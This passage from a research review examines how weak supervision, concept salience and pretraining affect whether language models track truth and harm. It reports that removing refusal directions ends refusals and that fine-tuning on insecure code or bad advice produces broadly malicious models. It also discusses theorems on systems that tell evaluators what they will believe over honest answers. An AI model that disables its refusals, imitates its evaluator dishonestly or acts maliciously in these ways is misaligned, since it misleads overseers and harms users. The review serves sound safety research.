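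To find out what this mechanism depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help with embezzling money and one for help with managing it honestly. Each swap covered either all the activations that feed into the refusal decision or only their parts along k moral directions. The transfer for a swap is

R(k) = effect of swapping k moral directions / effect of swapping everything

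Reblitz-Richardson calculated it separately for the model's refusal and for its moral judgment of the request.

| Moral directions swapped (k) | Transfer for moral judgment | Transfer for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal rather than the wider moral content its judgments use. Consistent with this, removing the refusal direction ended the model's refusals but lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments only slightly, from 75% to 73%.

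The conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. A transfer of 0.33 means the harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal. The difference between judgment and refusal is also uncertain because there were only 42 pairs, and the study's 95% interval for a closely related difference includes zero. The swaps measured internal signals of refusal rather than written replies, partly because OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests in one test.

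The full causal test covers only OLMo, and a more limited version gave a different result for Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, swapping the moral directions gave a transfer of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, while swapping the harm direction alone gave 0.59 for refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 75% to 60%. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral content. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive, and for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, the study provides only correlational evidence that refusal depends on harm.

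The difference between OLMo and Llama suggests that training affects how much of its moral understanding a model uses when it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training the components behind refusal to draw on the directions the model already uses for moral judgment, but has not tested whether this would make refusals more robust.

### Harm that a model detects but does not act on

Assistants often comply with harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training data. They might fail to recognise the harm, or recognise it but not refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The assistants refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Khmer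 and Yoruba.

The researchers took a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the assistants seldom refused. The benchmark's harmful and harmless requests are not matched pairs, so some of this separation may come from wording. But the direction also affected behaviour, since removing it reduced refusals in high-resource languages and adding it increased them in low-resource ones.

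Harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores than those in high-resource languages, which could stop an assistant from refusing them. In a made-up example, harmful requests in English score 6 on average and harmless ones 0, and the assistant refuses anything above 3. In Yoruba, the averages are 2 and −2. A probe with its boundary at 0 would still separate harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba, but the assistant would comply with a typical harmful one because its score is below 3.

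Aziz and colleagues corrected for the shift by using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to adjust a classifier based on the high-resource harm directions. They then strengthened the harm signal when the classifier detected harm and removed it otherwise. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

The assistants still answered about a third of the harmful requests. In Qwen, the classifier had recognised most of these as harmful, but the model answered them even with a stronger harm signal. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of them. The paper's title is too strong as a general claim, since weak detection also seems to matter in some models.

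Correcting a shift of this kind might not require very accurate labels. Suppose a supervisor sets the boundary halfway between the average scores of requests labelled harmful and harmless. The true averages are μ_H and μ_N, the groups are equal in size, and a random fraction e of each group has the wrong label. The averages of the labelled groups are then

labelled harmful: (1 − e)μ_H + eμ_N

labelled harmless: (1 − e)μ_N + eμ_H

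The midpoint is (μ_H + μ_N)/2 for any value of e. In the Yoruba example, the boundary would be 0 with either perfect labels or 30% errors, apart from sampling noise. But a supervisor who systematically misses the less obvious harmful requests would set the boundary too high.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken the link that developers have built between harm and refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harm remained decodable in all 138 text models tested after fine-tuning on harmless data, even though this training made refusals less reliable. A supervisor who checked these models only with a harm probe would not notice that their refusals had become less reliable.

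### Whether weak labels could build the link

None of these studies trained a model on weak labels, so they don't show what such training would do. The premise of use requires only that the student act on its concept of harm after training, even if the base model didn't, and the training itself could connect the concept to the model's behavior. OLMo gained a refusal mechanism in post-training that its base model mostly lacked, which is some evidence that post-training can create such a connection.

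A simplified calculation shows how weak labels could work. Suppose training changes only the final weights, r, that turn activations into a score for refusing. They start at zero, and half of the requests have the label "refuse". The first step of logistic regression changes the weights in proportion to

Δr ∝ μ_refuse − μ_comply

where the two terms are the average activations of the requests with each label. This is the direction that a difference-of-means probe would find, so random errors shorten it without changing where it points, as they did for truth. With 30% errors, the first step is 40% as large as with perfect labels. Weak labels therefore start to connect refusal to harm, only more slowly.

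Training on weak labels connects refusal to harm, but also to everything else that differs between harmful and harmless requests. If the two groups differ by 2 along a harm direction and by 3 along a direction for alarming words, the first training step makes refusal depend more on the words than on harm. Correct labels have the same problem, so more accurate supervision would not solve it. Real fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers and may make the concept itself more linear.

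Researchers could test whether weak labels build the right link by applying swaps to a weak-to-strong experiment:

1. Choose a base model in which a probe detects the concept, but swapping the concept's activations between matched inputs has little effect on behaviour.
2. Fine-tune one copy on weak labels, another on correct labels and a third on shuffled labels.
3. Write pairs of inputs that differ in the concept but would get the same label from the weak supervisor. Write other pairs that would get different labels from the supervisor but do not differ in the concept.
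4. Swap activations within both kinds of pair, in all three copies, and compare the effects with those of random directions.

If training has linked the student's behaviour to the concept, swaps within the first kind of pair should change that behaviour much more than swaps within the second kind. A student that has learned to imitate its supervisor should show the opposite pattern. The copy trained on shuffled labels would show how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning alone.

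The tests should include written replies as well as the verdicts the labels covered, because a student trained to give verdicts could easily use the concept only for those. They should also measure what the model writes, since internal effects in Phi-4-mini often left refusals unchanged. If the new link explains why students outperform their supervisors, students with a higher PGR should also depend more on the concept.

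## What it means for a concept to be salient

Capable models encode truth, harm and many other concepts, and a set of partly wrong labels usually fits several of them. To call the intended concept salient is to assume that training leads the model to that concept first, but Burns and colleagues do not define the term and list a good definition among the questions for future work.

Researchers can use salience to predict whether a student model will recover the truth from weak labels only if they can measure salience before training the student. If they instead call truth salient because the student recovered it, or not salient because the student copied its supervisor, their reasoning is circular.

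### Five candidate measures

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Linear separability | Train a probe on correct labels and record its accuracy |
| Share of variance | Calculate how much of the variation in the activations the concept accounts for |
| Zero-shot accuracy | Ask the model directly, without examples, and count the correct answers |
| Labels needed | Count the labels that training requires before the model relies on the concept |
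| Mutual predictability | Show the model all the labels but one and record how confidently it predicts the missing one |

Burns and colleagues suggest linear separability as a measure of salience. If a linear probe could nearly match the best fine-tuned model, researchers could greatly narrow their search for the intended concept by considering only linear probes. But a probe trained on correct labels shows how easy a concept is to find once someone has specified it. A model might encode truth, sentence length and the supervisor's opinion equally well, in which case all three would get the same score.

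A network can report two concepts equally accurately even when one explains more of the variance in its representations. In one experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network learned to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four inputs was odd or even. It learned the easy feature much sooner but eventually reported both perfectly. The paper measures variance separately from accuracy and finds that a feature can explain more of the variance because it is simple or because the network learned it early.

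Zero-shot accuracy can be low for a concept that a model represents well. The base Llama models that Wen and colleagues tested for their label-free method often did no better than guessing when asked directly, even with a carefully optimised prompt. But after training on its own labels, one of them did nearly as well as it did when trained on correct labels, so asking it directly had evidently not shown what it could do. Burns and colleagues also found that prompting worked poorly for most of their models, but for the largest ones, five examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks.

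Counting the labels needed before a model relies on a concept is the measure of salience closest to what the premise requires, because it can account for competing features. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes experiments suggesting that the amount of fine-tuning data needed before a model relies on the intended feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract compared with a spurious one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) credits Lovering and colleagues with a related finding, that a feature's influence on a model's decisions can be predicted from how easy it is to extract after pretraining together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data. This evidence consists of examples on which the two features disagree. When the competing feature is the supervisor's own opinion, the label on every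 such example matches that opinion, so adding labels strengthens the model's reliance on it.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how pretraining could reduce the number of labels needed. Its strong model is a two-layer network that starts with information about which subspace of its inputs contains a concept, but not about the concept's direction within that subspace. The paper proves that training on a weak model's outputs can find the direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace. For s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, whether the full input has 4,000 dimensions or 40,000. However, the proof assumes that the weak model is already almost right about the concept, and the guaranteed limit on the strong model's error can't fall below a level set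 partly by the weak model's error. The result therefore explains how relatively few weak labels could locate a concept, but not how a strong model corrects the weak model's mistakes.

### When a student corrects its supervisor

A small calculation shows why separability is not enough. Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, with equal numbers of each. The supervisor's label y is also 1 or −1 and matches T 80% of the time, with mistakes equally common on true and false statements. The average of y × T is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the labels split into two parts:

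y = 0.6T + r

The leftover r is uncorrelated with T and reflects the supervisor's errors. On a true statement, r is 0.4 if the label is right and −1.6 if it is wrong. On a false statement, the signs flip.

Suppose the student represents T and r along separate directions, and we fit its output weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Because T and r are uncorrelated, the penalty shrinks each part separately, and the student's score for a statement is

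score = 0.6g_T · T + g_R · r, where g = v / (v + λ)

Here v is the variance of the activations along the direction in question, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The fractions g_T and g_R show how much of each part survives. On a true statement with a correct label, the score is 0.6g_T + 0.4g_R, which is always positive. On a mislabelled true statement it is

0.6g_T − 1.6g_R

which is positive only if g_R is below 0.375g_T. False statements give the same condition.

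A student that meets this condition corrects all of its supervisor's mistakes and scores 100%, while one that doesn't copies them all and scores 80%, the same as its supervisor. With a ceiling of 100%, PGR jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

| Variance of T | Variance of r | Penalty λ | g_T | g_R | g_R / g_T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Corrects every mistake |
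| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Copies every mistake |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.73 | Copies every mistake |

A probe trained on correct labels would separate true statements from false ones perfectly in all three rows. The second student copies the errors because they are more prominent in its activations. The third has the same activations as the first, but its weaker penalty lets it fit the labels more closely. Salience in this example therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the model.

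The threshold also depends on the accuracy of the labels, and truth has to be more prominent when they are less accurate. If the supervisor is right a fraction a of the time, g_R / g_T has to be below (2a − 1) / 2a, which is 0.44 for 90% accuracy, 0.29 for 70% and 0.17 for 60%.

The sudden jump comes from strong assumptions. The student represents truth and the supervisor's errors along one direction each, without noise. Every mistake is equally easy to recognise, the test statements resemble the training statements, and there are enough labels that chance has no effect. Training changes only the output weights. In practice, some mistakes would be easier to predict than others, so PGR would rise gradually as g_R fell.

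The assumption that the student represents r at all is also substantial. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. If the student can't represent r, g_R is zero and the student corrects all of the supervisor's error. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students.

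Stopping training early works much like the penalty. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard approximation for very wide networks, in which the fraction of a feature that the network has learned by time t is

g(t) = 1 − e^(−kt)

The rate k is higher for features that dominate the training data. Suppose k is four times as high for truth as for the supervisor's errors. The ratio g_R / g_T then starts at 0.25 and rises as training continues. It passes 0.375 when the student has learned about 71% of the truth feature and 27% of the error feature, and from then on the student copies its supervisor.

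Burns and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy on the correct labels often improved at first, then started to drop well before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest gave only about a third of that gain.

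*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that earlier theories explain why a student can outperform its teacher by assuming that the student has greater capacity, heavier or different regularisation, or early stopping. It also identifies conditions, including limits on the number of labels, in which a student can improve on its teacher without any of these.

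### Truth as the shortcut

Ridge regression's penalty makes it favour high-variance features, but neural networks can have the same preference without a penalty. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract and use it. In one test, a core feature matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

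The effect was much weaker in linear networks, and Hermann and colleagues prove that it disappears there under simplifying assumptions, including that examples vary little within each class. Lim and colleagues find that when the variation is larger, prominent features dominate even a linear network after training has finished. In their formula, this variation plays the same role as λ in ridge regression. Both groups expect the preference in the non-linear networks that developers use, though neither tested language models.

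Researchers usually treat this preference as a defect. A network trained to recognise waterbirds may instead learn to recognise water, because most waterbirds in its training photographs appear in front of it. Weak supervision relies on the same preference. The supervisor's opinion predicts the labels perfectly and truth predicts them only 80% of the time, so truth has to be the shortcut that the student learns in place of the more predictive feature.

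### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues call their label-free method internal coherence maximization. They calculate the mutual predictability of a set of labels as

P = Σ log p(label i | example i and all the other labels)

The search typically starts from eight examples with random labels. It then picks one example at a time and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given all the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, the search tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best one. The overall score also includes a penalty for contradictions. The search sometimes accepts a label that lowers this score, though less often as it goes on, which helps it recover from poor early choices.

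Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, and the same pair for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. If honesty is labeled more harmless than lying, the model can predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labeling lying and cheating as more harmless would be equally consistent, so the method relies on the model assigning those labels a lower probability, given what "harmless" means.

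On TruthfulQA, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses only logical consistency, reached 63% accuracy, about 28 points below the newer method, which also uses mutual predictability. This is good evidence that mutual predictability identifies truth better than consistency does. Removing the newer method's penalty for contradictions made its TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, but on preference data the search then nearly always gave every example the same label.

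A concept can also be more salient to a model than to people. Human annotators correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 60% of the time, while the method was right about 80% of the time, matching training on correct labels.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain such results in terms of compression. A set of labels that a model can predict takes little information to specify. If the model gives each of 100 yes-or-no labels a probability of 90% given the earlier ones, the whole set takes about 15 bits, compared with 100 bits for random labels. Choosing coherent labels therefore means choosing labels that are simple to specify using the pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues prove that generalising from a limited number of correct labels in this way optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, if the model's probabilities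 are close to those of the process that produces the right answers. They offer a conjecture for the case with no correct labels.

The method performed at chance on the sun-poem test, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Llama had no way to predict that rule, so the test violates the condition on the model's expectations by design.

The candidate measures disagree about this concept. A probe trained on very few correct labels could presumably detect mentions of the sun almost perfectly, so the concept would look salient by both separability and the number of labels needed. Zero-shot accuracy would be at chance, which would make it look non-salient. Mutual predictability could support either conclusion. Given 100 pairs labelled by the sun rule, Llama would probably predict the next label easily, so the correct labels might score well. But nothing steered the search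 towards them, because labels based on ordinary poetic quality also predict one another.

Weak labels could solve this problem. If a supervisor picked the poem about the sun 70% of the time, with random errors, the labels would steer the search toward the rule. The failure is therefore much stronger evidence against using no supervisor than against using an unreliable one.

### Features that are easier to find than truth

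Logical consistency leaves the choice of concept wide open. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove this for CCS, which looks for a probe that gives the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question opposite and confident probabilities. Take any property h of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

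L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's answer to every question is h. The proof does not show that a linear probe can always express h or that training will find it. Which feature training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each film-review prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, label-free probes had been good at distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance after this change. Many of them instead identified the added word perfectly.

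Canavan and colleagues tried more realistic distractions on a wider range of methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and modified one at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with the modified solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement was the most salient of the three features. This is plausible but partly circular, because they did not measure salience separately.

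Two other datasets contained a naturally occurring competing feature. When the prompt asked about the political leaning of public statements, every method tracked political leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of probes based on the main directions of variation still tracked political leaning. On comments from news sites, all but one of the methods tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. The exception was a method that repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier answers, so no method avoided the wrong concept on both datasets.

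One method that failed was a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing two numbers. Correct labels from a different kind of problem did not help enough. A method can also learn the salient feature when no right answer exists. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' blog post on the study, reports that the method that reuses its own answers marked every liberal position as correct when given statements of political values.

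Labels from a weak supervisor would rule out some of these rival concepts. Political leaning and factual correctness were unrelated in this dataset. If a supervisor labels 70% of the statements correctly and its errors are unrelated to politics, the labels match factual correctness 70% of the time and political leaning only 50%, so training should favor correctness. But if the supervisor tends to believe statements from one side, its errors will correlate with political leaning, and the student can fit the labels better by learning both concepts.

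### Making a concept more salient

If salience limits what weak labels can do, raising it should improve the results. Burns and colleagues tried this on the preference data used for ChatGPT, where recovery had been poor. Each item is a conversation with two or more possible replies, which people have ranked. Before training the student on weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, without using the rankings. They call this step generative fine-tuning.

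PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points. The researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the gain does not come from comparing an improved student with the original ceiling. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which requires correct labels to identify, PGR reached about 30–40%.

This is the most direct evidence that salience can be changed, but other explanations remain possible. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have learned something new about good replies as well as making better use of what it already knew. The researchers also didn't measure the salience of the preferences before and after the extra training. The method doesn't select the intended concept either, so text that makes quality more salient could also make salient whatever fools the people who judge quality.

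### The supervisor's opinion

The supervisor's own opinion is the most important rival, because it fits every label. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, the student has copied at least 15 mistakes. Adding a confidence term to the training objective reduced this copying. In a few settings, the student matched the truth more often than it matched its supervisor's labels.

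Language models can represent other people's opinions so prominently that label-free probes find those opinions instead of the correct answer. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues told Chinchilla that Alice was an expert on film reviews whom everyone copied, then gave it a randomly chosen verdict from Alice on each review. The probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general views without giving any verdicts, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts it applied to. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion emphatically to get an equally clear result.

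The ridge example can include such an opinion directly. A model is more likely to represent the supervisor's verdict, S, than the leftover r, and the verdict overlaps with truth. If the student has one direction for truth with variance v_T and one for the verdict with variance v_S, and the supervisor is again right 80% of the time, the student corrects mistakes only if

v_S / v_T + 0.64v_S / λ < 0.6

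With a very strong penalty, the second term vanishes, and truth has to be about 1.7 times as prominent as the supervisor's verdict. As the penalty weakens, the second term grows without limit, so the student will copy the supervisor if training fits the labels closely enough, however faintly it represents the supervisor's verdict.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two more general results of this kind. The paper studies how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that its developers cannot observe. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An honest system gives its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator would believe. For example, the two may agree about all the code a human engineer can check but disagree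 about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The first theorem applies when the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. Every fully capable system is then an evaluation simulator. The second applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. A training method that has no preference between equally capable systems may then produce the simulator instead of the honest system.

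These theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. "Fully capable" means that the system's answers earn the maximum reward in every circumstance considered, which corresponds to ridge regression with no penalty. Students in weak-to-strong experiments beat their supervisors because they fall short of that standard. The second theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is, and it assumes that training favours neither of the two systems, an assumption that fails if truth is salient. The theorems also assume that feedback depends only on behaviour, so they don't cover training that uses a model's activations.

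Still, the first theorem gives a reason to worry about better optimisation. More labels, longer training and more capable students all tend to bring a model closer to the best possible fit, which with a fallible supervisor means imitating the supervisor, mistakes included. Larger students copy fewer of a small model's mistakes, but this offers limited reassurance because human errors are probably easier to imitate. Early tests by Burns and colleagues suggested that students generalise worse when the supervisor's errors are easier to imitate. If training loss on human labels keeps falling, the student may therefore be learning the supervisor's mistakes.

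## How pretraining text makes some concepts more salient than others

Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, so a concept should become salient if tracking it often improves predictions and nothing simpler would improve them as much. Truth probably meets both conditions for common facts. Plain malice probably meets them too, but the finer distinctions in a developer's safety rules probably don't.

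### Why predicting text could create a truth direction

Someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better. Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

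They study a simplified world in which every text has four parts: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Each text therefore has a hidden truth bit that applies to both halves.

Suppose a model has memorised all the facts and has to predict the second attribute. If it ignores the first half of the text, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time. If it checks the first half, it can be certain of the correct attribute in true texts and spread its probability evenly over all attributes in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the prediction loss by log₂(1/ρ) bits on a true text and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on a false one. The average saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

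H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.5, the truth bit saves 1 bit on every text. At ρ = 0.99, when falsehoods are rare, it saves only 0.014 bits on each true text but 6.6 bits on each false one. The average is 0.08 bits, so tracking truth saves about a twelfth as much as it does at ρ = 0.5.

To test whether real text has this property, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

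This support is weaker than it sounds. The annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a factory did not close contains a "false" event but no false statement. False events also cluster only slightly. After one false event, the chance that another event in the same article is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. Knowing the first event's status would therefore reduce uncertainty about the second's by roughly 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if all events in an article shared one truth value. Small reductions can add up over trillions of tokens, and falsehoods may cluster more on conspiracy forums than in newspapers, but the news data don't show that.

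### Memorising facts before encoding truth

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on texts of this kind, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that point it confidently predicted the correct attribute even in false texts. A linear probe couldn't separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its predictions on false texts. This order makes sense because a model can't detect that an attribute is wrong until it has learned the right one.

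The researchers also worked out how the small model does this. It represents a subject and its correct attribute as approximate opposites, so they nearly cancel when it averages them, while a wrong attribute leaves a remainder. The remainders point in different directions for different facts, so no flat boundary can separate true from false yet. The model then normalises each list of activations, rescaling it to a fixed length. Suppose that length is 1 and every list also contains a fixed entry of 1. If there is no remainder, the entry stays at 1. If the remainder has length 2, the list has length √5, and rescaling shrinks the entry to about 0.45. A threshold on this entry now separates true from false for every fact. Rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

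The truth encoding took longer to appear when falsehoods were rarer. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, where the truth bit saves only 0.011 bits per text, but not when the training data contained no falsehoods.

Full-sized models behave partly as the hypothesis predicts. Llama-3-8B gave the correct completion of a third statement a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations tended to raise that probability again. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, recall of facts rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 66% at step 20,000 and 88% at the end of training, while the AUROC of a truth probe rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and then 0.83. The two improved together for much of training, and Pythia did not show the small model's sharp second phase. Normalisation did not seem to create the separation in Pythia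 either, so the researchers present their mechanism as one plausible route among several.

Even if the account is right, the concept that pretraining makes salient only approximates truth. In the simplified world, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows a subject. If most texts repeat a misconception, a model would predict them better by grouping the misconception with true statements. Also, the feature that helps it predict the next statement is the writer's reliability, and real writers are often right about some things and wrong about others. The same training could therefore teach a model to represent someone who is right 70% of the time, which is what a student needs in order to imitate a weak supervisor.

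### Frequency and linear structure

A model may know something without representing it in a simple linear form, and frequency seems to affect which form it takes. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation they fitted a formula

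o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the list of activations for the subject ("Miles Davis"), o is the list from which the model produces its answer ("trumpet"), and W and b are the same for every subject. They scored the formula by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar".

They then counted how often subjects and answers appeared together in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. The counts and the scores had a correlation of 0.82. The average score passed 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, and about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

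OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the linear formula worked for only 44% of cases. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining text. High accuracy on a task therefore doesn't guarantee a linear encoding that simple training could find. The study covers relations between names, not concepts like truth or harm, and common relations might also be simpler in ways unrelated to frequency.

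Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* because they changed the pretraining text themselves. They trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

When 4chan supplied 25% of the pretraining text, the average accuracy of toxicity probes rose by only about one percentage point, although more parts of the network became especially good at detecting toxicity. The 4chan text had a much larger effect on later attempts to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups.

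| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model with 4chan data started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after every treatment. The row for preference training is the most relevant to weak supervision, because both models learned from the same general-purpose preference labels, yet the labels removed far more toxicity from the model trained on more toxic text. Judged by the probes alone, the two models would have seemed almost the same.

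Li and colleagues think that a rare concept has to share directions with other concepts, so changing it disturbs them too. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, adding examples of an under-represented feature reduced its overlap with the others. Too much toxic text seems counterproductive, since the benefit for steering shrank when the share of toxic text rose above 10%. The 4chan experiment is confounded because models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. It also concerns abusive language, which is easier to recognise from wording than most other harms.

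### Rare standards and cheap substitutes

Tracking the truth bit gives the full saving only if no simpler feature carries the same information. If one does, tracking the concept as well removes only the uncertainty that feature leaves. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, knowing which ones would save a full bit in predicting the replies, and alarming vocabulary correctly indicates whether a request is harmful 95% of the time. A model that tracks only vocabulary saves 1 − H(0.95), or 0.71 bits. Tracking harm as well saves the remaining 0.29 bits.

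This is a reason to expect safety concepts to be less salient than capability concepts. Topic and tone reveal a lot about whether a request is harmful, and many harm probes have turned out to depend on wording. Topic and tone reveal much less about whether a line of algebra is correct, and the lines after a mistake often depend on it. Similarly, the output printed after a piece of code depends on what the code does.

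Ordinary text also rarely includes an assistant's answer followed by a verdict on whether it met a safety standard. If such verdicts appear in one passage in a million, tracking the standard reduces average pretraining loss by a millionth as much as it would if they appeared in every passage. Instead of learning the standard as a separate concept, the model may represent it as a combination of more common ones, such as danger, illegality and rudeness. This combination would match the standard in many cases but not the difficult ones.

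This argument is theoretical, and some evidence points against it. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Wu and Wei's probes needed far fewer labels to detect plain harmful requests than to detect false statements equally well. The comparison puts truth at a disadvantage because a model this small hasn't learned many of the facts, but it still suggests that broad harm is at least as easy to find as some capability concepts.

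### Narrow training that changes a model's whole character

Stronger evidence that some safety concepts are salient comes from experiments that made models less safe. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect does not depend on it.

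The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and bad answers received higher scores. A score carries much less information than a full example answer, but training on scores still caused broad misalignment. The researchers infer that the broad trait is "easy to specify", possibly because the model already represents it. The weak-label argument relies on a similar effect, in which a crude signal selects a concept that it doesn't describe.

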